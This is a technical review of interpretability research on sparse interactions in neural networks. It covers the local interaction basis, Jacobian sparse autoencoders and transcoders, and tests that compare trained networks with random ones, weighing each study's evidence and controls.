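Bushnaq and colleagues first tested the method on modular addition, in which the network takes two whole numbers below 113 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Researchers already know that small transformers do this by representing each number as an angle, at several frequencies, and computing the angle of the sum. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five one-layer transformers from different random starts, and all five reached 100 per cent accuracy on pairs left out of training.

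The new basis needed fewer edges than principal components to keep accuracy above 99.9 per cent across the attention layer in all five networks. Across the MLP layer, it needed fewer in three networks and more in two. It also left out more of the directions that the network doesn't use. The group counted features with incoming edges but no outgoing ones among the first 25 features between the attention and MLP layers. Across the five networks, they found 14 among the principal components and 3 in the new basis. They describe this as a rough count by eye.

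In the one setting where the right answer was known in advance, sparser interactions across the attention layer did not reliably come with purer features. A good feature for this task should mostly follow a single frequency, so the group took the ten most important features in each layer and counted those with over 90 per cent of their variance at one frequency. The two bases had equal counts in three networks. Principal components had more in a fourth, 16 to 14, and the new basis had more in the fifth, 13 to 5.

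The second test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The group trained five networks with two hidden layers of 60 neurons each. The new basis needed fewer edges than principal components in every layer of every network. About 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

Twenty-five edges is a tiny share of the 3,600 possible between the hidden layers, but the count doesn't show how the edges are arranged. There could be 25 features that each affect one other, or five features that all affect the same five others. In the second case, the network would use few features, and those features would interact as densely as possible. Rescaling by importance makes it easy to discard minor features, which probably explains some of the reduction in edges.

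These networks were also weak, classifying 46.6 to 48.4 per cent of test images correctly, against 41 per cent for a linear classifier on the raw pixels and 87 per cent for an early convolutional network. A network that does only slightly better than a linear classifier may be computing something close to a linear function, and for linear layers the method always finds one-to-one connections. The CIFAR-10 result is the cleanest in the study, but it comes from a favorable case.

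The same networks did produce one convincing feature. A path of thick edges ran through the graph from the pixels to the output, and every feature along it helped to separate the animal classes from the vehicle classes. In the last layer, the single direction on this path separated the two groups almost as well as the whole network. Its AUROC, the probability of correctly ranking a random pair of images, one from each group, was 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the network. Principal components spread the distinction over several directions.

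Whether an image showed an animal or a vehicle explained only 54 per cent of the variance in this feature. The rest could have been noise, or the feature could also have carried other information the network used. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the feature's value on each image with its average for the correct group. Accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. Removing useful information should have lowered accuracy, so the leftover variance was probably mostly noise. However, the intervention gives the network part of the right answer, so some improvement would be expected with any feature that later layers read as "animal or vehicle". The result confirms what the feature does, but not that sparse interactions made it possible to find, because a method that only looked for directions with a large effect on the next layer might have found it too.

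### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation makes simple counts of connections misleading in transformers such as GPT-2. Before each attention and MLP layer, it divides a token's activations by their standard deviation. Every input feature affects this divisor, and the divisor affects every output feature. With 768 features on each side, that makes about 590,000 connections, even though the operation is simple to describe.

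Bushnaq and colleagues split the operation in two. The first part calculates the variance and adds it to the stream as a feature, which they exclude from the rotation. The second part divides all the other features by the matching amount. Most features then connect only to their counterpart on the other side, while the variance feature is a hub that connects to everything. The graph has roughly 3,000 edges instead of 590,000. In GPT-2 small, the strongest input to the hub was a feature that marks the first token of a text, where the residual stream is unusually large.

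A person found this sparse description by recognising the shared quantity and giving it a node. No rotation of the axes would have produced it. If an MLP layer also relied on a shared quantity that nobody had recognised, its part of the graph would still look dense, even though a short description of the computation existed.

### Results on language models

The researchers then studied GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M, a model with about a million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They allowed the loss to rise by up to 0.1, at which point the model gives the correct next token roughly 10 per cent less probability. They chose this limit arbitrarily, to compare the two bases, and don't claim that such a rise is harmless.

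Within that limit, they could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the edges in GPT-2 small in either basis. The new basis did slightly better in some early attention layers and most MLP layers, but the differences were noisy, and Bushnaq and colleagues summarise the result in their post as no improvement. In TinyStories-1M, the new basis was consistently sparser in both the attention and MLP layers, though they describe the improvement as slight.

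In a layer with 768 features, removing 80 to 95 per cent of the edges still leaves each feature with between 38 and 154 connections on average. Principal components did about as well without using any information about the next layer, so the step designed to make interactions sparse contributed little. The comparison also leaves out randomly chosen axes and untrained networks. Perhaps most edges in any large network are dispensable at this level of damage, in which case being able to remove 80 to 95 per cent of them would not be evidence about the effects of training.

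Most features in GPT-2 small were hard to interpret, but the four most important track a token's position in the text. One marks the first token, one grows steadily with position, and two oscillate. Position explains about 97 per cent of the variance in these four, though principal components gave much the same result. Among the other features, one responded most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names, with many exceptions. Another peaked on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and was lowest on the token "cos", but neither fact helped predict its intermediate values. Bushnaq and colleagues say that SAE latents seemed easier to interpret.

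The graph was no easier to interpret than the features. The first two position features had strong edges to most of the attention layer's outputs, which makes sense because attention often depends on position. The researchers could interpret little else about the edges across the attention and MLP layers, and they searched the graph for modules but found none.

### Why the method may have failed

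Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their opening assumption is wrong. If a language model has more features than dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own axis, and a sparse computation will look dense whichever axes are chosen. Suppose three features lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and each feeds a different later feature. The intended graph has three connections. Two perpendicular axes can line up with at most one of the three directions, so at least two later features must each read from both axes, making at least five connections. With tens of thousands of features in 768 dimensions, nearly every axis would carry a little of nearly every feature.

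This explanation is reasonable, and it is consistent with the greater success of SAEs at finding readable features. But the experiments didn't test it, and they don't rule out several others.

The method may have picked the wrong rotation. The ReLU example shows that it can miss sparser axes in a layer of two neurons, and nobody knows how often this happens in a layer of 768 dimensions. The agreement between the local and global versions is only weak evidence that the rotation is right, because both sum squared derivatives in the same way. The method also ignores synchronised neurons, so it can miss the sparser descriptions they allow.

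The sample of Jacobians may have been too small. For GPT-2 small, the group calculated principal components from 50,000 texts but Jacobians from only 500, about half a million tokens, because even those took roughly 24 hours of GPU time. For TinyStories-1M they used Jacobians from 50,000 texts, and there the new basis consistently did better. The two models also differ greatly in size, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered. The researchers chose not to repeat the GPT-2 test with more data, arguing that even an improvement from 80 to 90 per cent of edges removed would have been too small for the kind of analysis they had in mind.

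A reader of the post suggested that derivatives might miss important connections in attention layers. Attention uses the softmax function to divide its weight among tokens, and when one token takes nearly all the weight, small changes have almost no effect. According to a reply, gradients taken along a whole path from a baseline gave qualitatively similar results, which makes this explanation less likely.

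Pooling the data could also hide sparsity. The ablation removes an edge on every token or on none, so a feature that depends on only a few inputs at a time, but on different ones in different texts, has to keep all of its edges. A test that removed different edges for each token might have found sparse interactions in the same model with the same axes.

Finally, there may be no sparse interactions to find. GPT-2 small may compute many of its features from many inputs, however we describe the network. We can't use the LIB results to distinguish this from the other explanations, because each would produce the same dense graph.

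### What came next

The Apollo Research group that developed the method gave up the rotation but kept sparse interactions as its criterion. Its January 2025 post, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, distinguishes features of the activations, which describe patterns in a layer's values, from features of the model, which are the variables that the network's own computations use. The post proposes to identify the model's features by looking for the description of the network with the fewest edges and with clearly separate modules.

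One of its examples shows why sparse activations and sparse interactions can favor different latents. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read color and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will learn one for each combination, because then only one latent is active at a time, whereas two would be active with separate latents for color and shape. Minimizing connections favors the separate latents. If the later features are blue, red, square and circle, the separate latents need only four connections, while the combination latents need eight, because each connects to two later features.

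In another example, ten neurons in an MLP layer together approximate $x^2$. The next layer uses only one direction in that ten-dimensional space, and the activations alone don't show which one. A reader pointed out that the principal components of the gradients do, and the second step of the LIB essentially computes these. No rotation can separate all the features in the post's larger version of the example, where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions at once, because there are twice as many useful directions as axes.

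One commenter questioned whether the simplest graph is necessarily the network's own. They argued that features can be useful even if they divide things up differently from the network, because an analyst may be able to work out the network's division from its later computations. A reply objected that the same is true of the raw neurons, which also contain all the information, and that the whole purpose of choosing features is to work out which variables the later layers use. The commenter then argued that the network doesn't operate in terms of "red square" or of "red" and "square" in the first place, so either set of features can be a correct translation, and a simpler graph is just more convenient for the reader. The exchange doesn't establish that the network uses the graph with the fewest edges, and the post offers that only as one way to make the idea precise.

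The post suggests two main ways forward besides guessing the structure in advance. One, which the group was already trying, is to decompose the weights instead of the activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) splits a network's parameters into components that add up to the original parameters. For each input, gradients estimate how much each component matters, and training pushes a few of the most important components to reproduce the full network's output without the others. A further penalty favors components that involve few layers and have low rank, meaning they read from and write to few independent directions. The method is designed to find simple mechanisms that are seldom active together, and it doesn't directly limit the number of connections between features.

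The other way is to learn features for several layers at once and penalise the connections between them. Unlike the LIB, this approach allows more features than dimensions, but also makes sparsity an explicit goal of training. A contributor to the discussion who had tried a related penalty in the work on weights found it brittle and painful to train, but cautioned that SAEs might not behave the same way. Farnik and colleagues tried this approach on SAEs, penalising the Jacobian between two dictionaries.

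## Training feature dictionaries with a penalty on the Jacobian

A Jacobian SAE (JSAE) is a pair of SAEs trained together, one on the input of an MLP layer and one on its output. Each SAE learns to reconstruct its own activations, while an extra term in the loss penalises strong connections between the two sets of latents. Farnik and colleagues introduced the method in February 2025.

The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. One reader of *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik's post presenting the work, found this confusing and asked why one wouldn't simply prune the model's weights if the goal is a sparse computation. The aim is a sparse description of the existing network, and pruning would produce a different one.

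### The function and its loss

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the activations entering the MLP layer and $\mathbf{y}$ the activations leaving it. The function from input latents to output latents is

$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k$$

which runs from right to left. It is the chain of decoder $d_x$, MLP $f$ and encoder $e_y$ described earlier, with a TopK step $\tau_k$ added at the start. The encoder also has a TopK step of its own.

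The first step applies TopK to input latents that have already been through it. This leaves their values unchanged but sets the derivatives with respect to inactive input latents to zero. Without this step, raising an inactive input latent slightly above zero would usually change an output latent a little. With 32 active output latents and 32,768 input latents, that would make about a million nonzero derivatives per token. The extra TopK reduces this to 1,024, so the penalty applies only to pairs of latents that are active on the same token.

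The loss for a token is

$$L = \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbf{x},\hat{\mathbf{x}}) + \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbf{y},\hat{\mathbf{y}}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors of the two SAEs, and $J$ is the Jacobian of $f_s$. Dividing by $k^2$ turns the sum into an average over the pairs of active latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ weights that average in the loss. With $\lambda = 0$, training produces two ordinary SAEs.

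In an early version, Farnik and colleagues passed the input SAE's reconstruction through the MLP and trained the output SAE on the result. This made training unstable. At the start the reconstruction was meaningless, so the output SAE could learn nothing useful from it, and later the output SAE's training data shifted every time the input SAE changed. They now train both SAEs on the model's real activations.

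### Computing only the active block

For a batch of a thousand tokens, the full Jacobian would have about a trillion entries. Farnik and colleagues compute only the $k \times k$ block for the active latents, using a formula that follows from the chain rule.

The MLP first computes $\mathbf{z} = W_1\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{b}_1$, which gives each neuron its input, and then $\mathbf{y} = W_2\,\phi(\mathbf{z}) + \mathbf{b}_2$, where $\phi$ is the nonlinearity. Suppose input latent $j$ rises by a tiny amount:

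- The activations move along the latent's decoder vector, so the input to neuron $\ell$ changes in proportion to $b_{\ell j} = (W_1 W_x^{\text{dec}})_{\ell j}$.
- The neuron's output changes by that amount times the slope of the nonlinearity at its present input, $\phi'(z_\ell)$.
- Output latent $i$ picks up the change with weight $a_{i\ell} = (W_y^{\text{enc}} W_2)_{i\ell}$. The final TopK step passes it on unaltered, because a tiny change doesn't affect which latents are active.

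Adding up the effects through all the neurons gives

$$J_{ij} = \sum_{\ell} a_{i\ell}\,\phi'(z_\ell)\,b_{\ell j}$$

or, for the whole block at once,

$$J^{\text{active}} = \big(W_y^{\text{enc}}W_2\big)\;\mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(\mathbf{z})\big)\;\big(W_1W_x^{\text{dec}}\big)$$

where the encoder matrix keeps only the rows for active output latents and the decoder matrix only the columns for active input latents. This takes three matrix multiplications: one for each bracket and one to combine them, since the diagonal matrix in the middle only rescales. For a model with 512-dimensional activations and 2,048 MLP neurons, the work comes to about 69 million multiplications per token. Combining the brackets for all 32,768 latents on each side would take over 2 trillion.

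Training a JSAE pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE. Two ordinary SAEs would take about 66 minutes, so the penalty adds roughly 9 per cent to the training time. The TopK rule makes the penalty easier to implement because the block is the same size for every token. According to Farnik's post, if the number of active latents varied, the code would need to mask out unused entries, and researchers would have to decide how to spread the penalty over tokens with different numbers of connections.

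The formula also shows that the connection between two latents is a sum over all the neurons in the layer. The penalty limits the size of this sum, not the number of neurons that contribute to it. For example, an input latent might raise two neurons equally, and an output latent might depend on one with weight 1 and the other with weight −1. If both neurons have the same slope, their contributions cancel and the Jacobian entry is zero, even though both neurons link the two latents. A large entry may also be spread over thousands of neurons. The post describes the result as breaking one black box into many tiny ones, each with a handful of inputs and one output, but how each tiny box works is still unexplained.

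### Sparsity against reconstruction

Farnik and colleagues trained JSAEs on three models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each pair of SAEs on 300 million tokens of text. In most experiments, each dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, or 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 49,152 for the middle one.

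Sparsity was measured by the share of pairs of active latents whose derivative exceeded various small thresholds, using 10.24 billion pairs from 10 million tokens of a separate collection of web text. This share was much lower for JSAEs than for ordinary SAEs, both in layer 15 of the largest model and in layer 3 of the smallest.

How much the Jacobian penalty worsens reconstruction depends on its coefficient, $\lambda$. At small values, JSAEs behave like ordinary SAEs, and above about 1 their reconstructions get worse on every measure. Some values in between make the connections much sparser and the reconstructions only slightly worse. Farnik and colleagues put the best value at about 0.5 for the 410-million-parameter model and about 1 for the 70-million-parameter model.

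They judged the harm from the penalty mainly by substituting the reconstructed activations into the model and measuring how much its predictions worsened, relative to setting the activations to zero. The score for a JSAE pair averages the results for the input and output SAEs. A good score shows that both dictionaries keep the information the model needs. It doesn't show that the model could work with only the strong connections, because the test leaves every connection in the MLP intact. Fillingham and colleagues later ran a test that does delete connections, and the advantage of JSAEs was smaller and varied from layer to layer.

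Nearly all the damage at high $\lambda$ was in the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues leave the reason to future work, but the penalty may be shortening the output SAE's encoder vectors. The Jacobian contains these vectors and the input SAE's decoder vectors. Training rescales every decoder vector to length 1 after each step, so the penalty can change the direction of the input SAE's decoder vectors but not their length. The output SAE's encoder vectors have no such constraint, and shortening them lowers every derivative but also makes the output latents too small to reconstruct the activations properly. If this is the cause, the damage is partly a sign that the penalty is shrinking connections rather than removing them. One could check by multiplying the output latents by a constant after training and measuring how much of the lost accuracy returns.

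The output SAE also generally reconstructed less well than the input SAE, and both did worse in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. Farnik and colleagues suspect that each layer needs its own $\lambda$.

### Fewer connections or smaller ones

An L1 penalty pushes every entry toward zero with the same force, whatever its size. This drives many entries to exactly zero when they are free parameters, but the entries of a Jacobian can't be set independently. Each input latent has a single decoder vector, which helps determine the derivative of every output latent with respect to that input latent, so removing one connection usually disturbs others. JSAE training therefore leaves many entries close to zero but not exactly zero.

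The L1 norm also falls when every entry shrinks, as in the two-neuron example earlier. Without a further constraint, an SAE could lower the penalty by making all its input latents ten times larger and their decoder vectors ten times shorter, which would divide every derivative by ten without changing the reconstruction. Fixing the length of the decoder vectors prevents this, as well as the corresponding rescaling of the output latents.

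To test whether the remaining effect was real sparsity, Farnik and colleagues compared the Jacobian's norms on layer 4 of the smallest model, over a million tokens. The L1 and L2 norms fell, while the L4 and higher norms stayed roughly constant. They conclude that the Jacobian gets slightly smaller overall, but that most of the change is an increase in sparsity.

This is good evidence that the strongest connections survive, but weaker evidence of how many weak ones disappear. For example, suppose a block has 1,024 entries, of which 32 are 0.3 and the other 992 are 0.02. If the weak entries shrink to 0.005 and the strong ones stay the same, the L1 norm halves, the L2 norm falls by 6 per cent and the L4 norm barely moves, which is the pattern that counts as sparsity. The share of entries above 0.01 also drops from 100 per cent to 3 per cent, even though every connection is still there.

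Such a change could still be useful. If each output latent has one strong input and 31 weak ones with random signs, the combined effect of the weak inputs falls from about 37 per cent of the strong one to about 9 per cent. But one would also expect this fall if the weak entries were interference from superposition and the penalty had tilted the encoder vectors to pick up less of it. In that case, the description would be cleaner, but the method would not have found any new structure.

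A fixed threshold is also hard to compare across models, because typical connection strengths differ. Among JSAE pairs in layer 3 of the smallest model, a typical connection has an average strength of 0.009, just under the threshold of 0.01 that Farnik and colleagues often use. In layer 15 of the largest model, it is 0.0007. The strongest connections there reach 0.2 to 0.4, several hundred times the typical value. The entries are certainly very uneven, but how uneven they were before the penalty matters more for judging the method.

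In the comments on the post, a reader proposed measures that don't depend on scale, such as the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm. Farnik replied that the L2 norm depends too heavily on the many small entries, and that dividing by the L4 norm or by the largest entry seemed more promising. The same reader raised a harder objection. If someone stretches all the model's activations along one direction and adjusts the weights to match, the model computes the same thing, but retrained SAEs would have larger latents along that direction and so different derivatives. JSAEs are vulnerable to this problem, while the local interaction basis avoids it because its axes don't depend on the starting coordinates.

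Farnik tried about a dozen penalties and found that one called SCAD gave a slightly better trade-off than L1. SCAD penalizes small entries as L1 does but levels off for large ones, so it shrinks strong connections less. The paper uses L1 because it is simpler.

The penalty and the counts both apply to one token at a time, so a sparse Jacobian doesn't guarantee a sparse graph for the whole layer.

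Farnik's post argues that interpretability is almost certainly doomed unless some sparse description of language models exists, and presents the work as a test of whether one does. It concludes that JSAEs show there is one, at least for MLP layers. But the sparsity could still come from the method. Farnik and colleagues also applied the same procedure to an untrained network, which is the comparison needed to rule that out.

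### Interpreting the latents and their connections

Farnik and colleagues tested whether JSAE latents are easier to interpret than ordinary SAE latents, as they might be if sparse interactions pick out more meaningful features. In their automatic test, a language model writes an explanation of each latent from examples of text that activate it, and a scorer checks how well the explanation distinguishes correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. They tested every odd-numbered layer of the 410-million-parameter model and every layer of the 70-million-parameter one, and JSAEs and ordinary SAEs scored about the same.

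This shows that the penalty does little harm, which is mainly what the test was meant to check, but it doesn't support the idea that sparse interactions lead to better features. Because the pipeline scores latents one at a time, it would miss any benefit that appears only when someone follows a computation from one latent to another. A reader of the post wrote that the work would be much more compelling with a clear improvement on some interpretability measure or a convincing example, and Farnik agreed.

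The paper's appendix does look at connected pairs. Farnik and colleagues first expected the strength of a connection to rise and fall with the activity of the two latents, but on a sample of 10,000 tokens most of the correlations were only about 0.1. They then ranked pairs by average connection strength over 10,000 web documents and collected short passages in which the strongest pairs were active. They publish five of these pairs, all from layer 15 of the largest model:

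| Input latent | Output latent |
|---|---|
| The start of a negative contraction, such as "didn" before "'t" | The same |
| "There" (weakly), and verbs such as "may" and "would" after it (strongly) | Both "there" and the verbs after it |
| Parts of German proper nouns (weakly) | The same |
| "Non-" | The same |
| Words and contexts to do with food service | The same |

In four of the five, the input and output latents respond to the same thing. These connections are easy to describe, but they show the MLP layer writing out a version of a feature it received, rather than combining several features into a new one. Another reader of the post suggested matching each output latent with the most similar input latent, which would be a useful baseline here. If this recovers most of the strong connections, the Jacobian adds little for these pairs.

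The pair involving "there" also shows that a connection can have a large derivative but make a small contribution. In one passage the output latent peaks at 4.7, while the input latent never exceeds 0.57. The derivative is at most 0.33, so if the relationship is linear, the input latent accounts for at most 0.19 of that 4.7. For the negative contractions, a derivative of 0.4 and an input of 19 are enough to account for the whole output. The penalty treats these connections as similar in strength because it uses the derivative without multiplying it by the input latent's activation. Integrated gradients would rank them very differently.

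Most connections are also rare. In the sample from the largest model, half of the pairs were active together about six times or fewer, which is too few to say much about what the connection does. Farnik and colleagues found the strongest pairs generally interpretable, but they consider interpreting them properly "very subtle and complex" and leave it for later.

### How JSAEs differ from transcoders

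A transcoder replaces the MLP's neurons with a single set of latents, while a JSAE keeps the MLP and has a set of latents on each side of it. The interesting connections are therefore between latents in different layers for transcoders, and between the two sets of latents around a single MLP for JSAEs. One commenter thought the two methods address the same problem and asked for a side-by-side comparison of the circuits they find.

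The main risk with a transcoder is that it may produce roughly the right outputs by a different computation from the MLP's. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for this in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They found many latents that closely copy a single MLP neuron, with matching input and output directions. In late layers, these latents typically account for about half or more of all latent activations. They were also the main source of agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and that of the MLP it imitates. The other latents varied more between training runs and stayed closer to their random starting weights.

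A JSAE avoids this mismatch because it takes its derivatives from the MLP itself, but its choice of latents could still be arbitrary. Training several JSAE pairs from different random starts and checking which connections recur would help show whether those connections belong to the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results also suggest that individual neurons are a stronger alternative than most researchers have assumed. After a small learned correction to the layer's output, a model that kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer matched the original model's predictions better than a model with transcoders did. The transcoders, however, reconstructed the activations more accurately and were much better at picking out specific two-word phrases.

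### Gated layers, attention and whole blocks

The original JSAEs work on one MLP layer at a time, and only on the type of MLP found in GPT-2 and Pythia. Most recent language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the input. If $g_\ell$ and $u_\ell$ are the readings for neuron $\ell$, its output is $\sigma(g_\ell)\,u_\ell$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The product rule gives the derivative with respect to the layer's input as

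$$\sigma'(g_\ell)\,u_\ell\,W_{\text{gate}}^{(\ell)} + \sigma(g_\ell)\,W_{\text{up}}^{(\ell)}$$

with one term for each reading. The efficient method still works with an extra matrix multiplication, and Farnik and colleagues expected the change to be fairly easy. Shabalin and Piotrowski use a closed-form Jacobian for gated MLPs in their comparison with transcoders.

It is less clear whether gated layers have sparse connections. A reader of Farnik's post pointed to evidence that transcoders work less well on these layers, and suggested that the extra flexibility of gating might make it harder for both methods to learn a sparse map from inputs to outputs. Gating also multiplies activations together, so one feature's effect can depend heavily on another feature, and a single derivative describes that effect less well.

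Fillingham and colleagues extended the penalty to an MLP block, which includes the normalisation before the MLP and the residual stream that runs past it. Normalisation made this difficult because its shared divisor adds a very large intermediate term when calculating the Jacobian. They replaced it with DynamicTanh, which acts on each number separately, and fine-tuned their tiny 216,000-parameter model to use it. The residual stream adds a direct path to each derivative, equal to the overlap between the input latent's decoder vector and the output latent's encoder vector. In superposition, this path adds more weak connections.

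One group could not train JSAEs effectively across whole transformer blocks, which contain attention as well as an MLP. Their alternative, the staircase SAE, doesn't use the Jacobian. Each layer's SAE reuses the latents of all earlier layers and adds some new ones, so a feature that passes through unchanged can keep the same latent instead of connecting to several new ones.

The derivatives across a block can be calculated if attention is simplified. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) does this between layers 3 and 4 of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, with 16,384 latents in each SAE and 32 active. It takes the Jacobian at one token and holds fixed everything that attention reads from earlier tokens. The resulting edges therefore leave out any effect that a latent has on later tokens, and producing such effects is much of what attention does. The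 paper uses the edges to draw a graph between existing dictionaries, not to train new ones with sparser connections.

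## Comparing trained networks with random ones

The connections between two SAEs with tens of thousands of latents each could be sparse even if the layer between them has learned nothing. Suppose the layer is linear, with random weights $M$, and its input activations are sparse combinations of feature directions $\mathbf{d}_j$. Its outputs are then sparse combinations of the directions $M\mathbf{d}_j$, with the same coefficients. If one SAE learns the first set of directions and the other learns the second, each output latent has one strong input, and the rest of its connections are interference. An MLP isn't linear, so the match would be less exact, but a sparse Jacobian in a trained network should still be compared with the Jacobian that the same method gives for a network with random weights. The random network shows how much sparsity the method and the data produce without any learned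 computation.

### Interpretability scores on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this kind of comparison for single latents. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, keeping 32 latents active per token. They then did the same for four altered versions of each model:

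- The model's saved weights from before training.
- Gaussian noise in place of every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- The same noise, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output) left in place.
- The trained weights, but with fresh noise in place of a token's input embedding each time the token occurs. This is a negative control, because nothing in the input identifies the token.

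Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE with the same kind of automatic interpretability test that Farnik and colleagues used, run by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained network and the three random networks overlapped, while the noise-embedding control stayed near chance. The random networks scored relatively poorly in the 70-million-parameter model, but the gap was smaller in larger models. Heap and colleagues got similar results in the two models for which they also trained SAEs on ten times as much text.

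The random networks scored well largely because their latents tended to respond to a single token. Samples from the largest random network include latents for "small", "tasks" and "Stark", which are easy to explain and check. By contrast, a latent from layer 8 of the trained network responded to a broader group of words about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this difference by the entropy of each latent's activation across distinct tokens, which is low if the latent responds to only one or two. Entropy rose with depth in the trained network, but the random networks' latents did not become more complex.

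Heap and colleagues also found that a random two-layer MLP can make its outputs look more superposed than its inputs. SAEs could represent superposed data much more easily than Gaussian noise, but after both had passed through the MLP, SAEs could represent them almost equally sparsely. They leave open how far this explains the results for transformers.

These tests show that readable latents on both sides of an MLP are not enough to establish that the connections between them reflect learned computation, although none of the tests measures connections.

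### The same control for the Jacobian

Farnik and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Heap's, applied the same comparison to JSAEs. They trained ordinary SAEs and JSAEs on layer 15 of Pythia-410M and layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using trained and re-initialised versions of each model. They measured sparsity as before, by the share of active pairs whose derivative exceeded various thresholds.

In both models, the trained network had a sparser Jacobian than the random one, regardless of the kind of SAE. The paper describes the trained network's Jacobian as "somewhat more sparse" with ordinary SAEs. The Jacobian penalty also produced a much larger relative improvement in the trained network than in the random one. The paper shows the shares only in bar charts.

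Farnik and colleagues conclude that training gives language models a sparse computational graph, and that JSAEs extract structure that only the trained network has. The difference between trained and random networks is smaller for ordinary SAEs, but in one way more informative. Ordinary SAEs aren't trained to have sparse connections, so the JSAE penalty can't have created the difference. The result would also be surprising if random MLPs simply passed token features through, as in the linear example, because they would then have sparse Jacobians too.

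### Scale and weight norms

The threshold count depends on scale, so it is a poor measure for comparing two networks. In a comment on Farnik's post, jacob_drori gave the example of training that only shrinks the MLP's output by a constant factor. The trained network would then seem sparser, even though its pattern of connections had not changed.

Scale alone could also explain why the penalty seems to help more in the trained network. Suppose the entries follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in the random network and 0.005 in the trained one, and the penalty halves every entry in both. The share of entries above 0.01 then falls by about half in the random network, from 62 to 32 per cent, and roughly 700-fold in the trained network, from 4.6 to 0.006 per cent. Real Jacobians have more extreme entries than a normal distribution, which would weaken this effect, but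 the effect disappears only if the tail of the distribution follows a power law.

Farnik and colleagues' checks on scale don't settle this, because they compare JSAEs with ordinary SAEs, not trained networks with random ones. In reply to the comment, Farnik agreed that more data on trained and random networks would be good, but said the comparison wasn't really a central claim of the paper. However, the abstract presents it as one of the main findings.

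The direction of any bias depends on how the researchers chose the random weights, which the paper doesn't specify. If the weights in both of the MLP's matrices were half as large in the random network, the MLP's derivatives would be roughly a quarter as large. That would make the random network look sparser, so the true difference would be greater than the reported one. Larger random weights would have the opposite effect. Heap and colleagues found that models with their original starting weights resembled trained models less than models with matched noise did, and they suspect differences in weight norms are the reason. A better test of the Jacobian would use random weights with matched norms and a measure that doesn't depend on scale, such as the largest 5 per cent of entries' share of the total.

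### Other differences between the networks

Even with matched norms, trained and random weights can differ in how they distribute their effect over directions. Training can concentrate a matrix's effect in a few directions, giving it a few large singular values, whereas Gaussian noise spreads the effect fairly evenly. Suppose a linear layer has 1,000 dimensions on each side, squared weights that sum to 1,000, and latents that point in random directions. If the weights are noise, about 75 per cent of the connections exceed 0.01 and 0.16 per cent exceed 0.1. If the layer instead reads from one direction and writes to one direction, 54 per cent exceed 0.01 and 1.6 per cent exceed 0.1. The second layer's strength is concentrated in fewer connections, so it looks sparser even by a measure that ignores scale. But all its connections run through the same one-dimensional bottleneck, and no latent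 has its own small set of inputs.

Researchers could test for this with random matrices that keep the trained singular values but have random singular vectors. Shuffling the entries within each trained matrix is a simpler control. It keeps any unusually large weights, which Gaussian noise would lose, but not the singular values. If the trained network still had a sparser Jacobian than both controls, the difference would have to come from how its weights are arranged.

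The activations differ as well. In a fully random transformer, the earlier layers are also random, so the SAEs learn different latents, many of which probably respond to single tokens. The comparison therefore changes both the features and the map between them. Training may also change the slopes of the MLP's neurons, which weight each neuron's contribution to the Jacobian. A neuron that is switched off contributes almost nothing, so if training leaves a tenth as many neurons switched on, and their contributions have random signs, a typical Jacobian entry will be about a third as large. Having few active neurons would be a real effect of training, but it is a form of activation sparsity and doesn't require each feature to depend on few others.

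One could separate the map from the features by randomising only the MLP under study and keeping the rest of the trained model. The input activations, and so the input SAE's training data, would then be the same for the trained and randomised MLPs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this kind of local re-initialisation as a possible null model, along with random rotations of a layer's representations. Rotating the MLP's output would be useless here, because a retrained output SAE could rotate its latents to match and recover the same Jacobian. Rotating the input just before it reaches the MLP would work as a control, because it changes which neurons respond to which features but keeps the singular values of both weight matrices. The paper also recommends applying a method to a whole family of null models, which would show how much the Jacobian's sparsity varies between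 random networks.

Differences in reconstruction quality could also explain the result. An SAE that reconstructs its activations poorly can reduce the Jacobian more easily, and the same penalty coefficient may reduce accuracy more in one network than in the other. Farnik and colleagues don't report how well their SAEs reconstruct the random networks' activations. Heap and colleagues found broadly similar reconstruction in trained and random networks, which is somewhat reassuring, but they studied the residual stream and used no Jacobian penalty. The fairest comparison would vary the coefficient in both networks and compare the Jacobians at equal reconstruction error. Farnik and colleagues chose their coefficient using the SAEs' effect on the model's predictions, but that measure wouldn't work for this comparison because a random model predicts badly with or without the SAEs.

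### From sparser connections to the network's own features

If the difference survived all these controls, it would show that training makes an MLP easier to describe with few connections. That would be a reason to keep looking for sparse descriptions, but it wouldn't show that the latents in any particular description are the variables the network uses. Similarly, English text compresses better than random letters because it has structure, but the strings a compression program stores don't have to be words.

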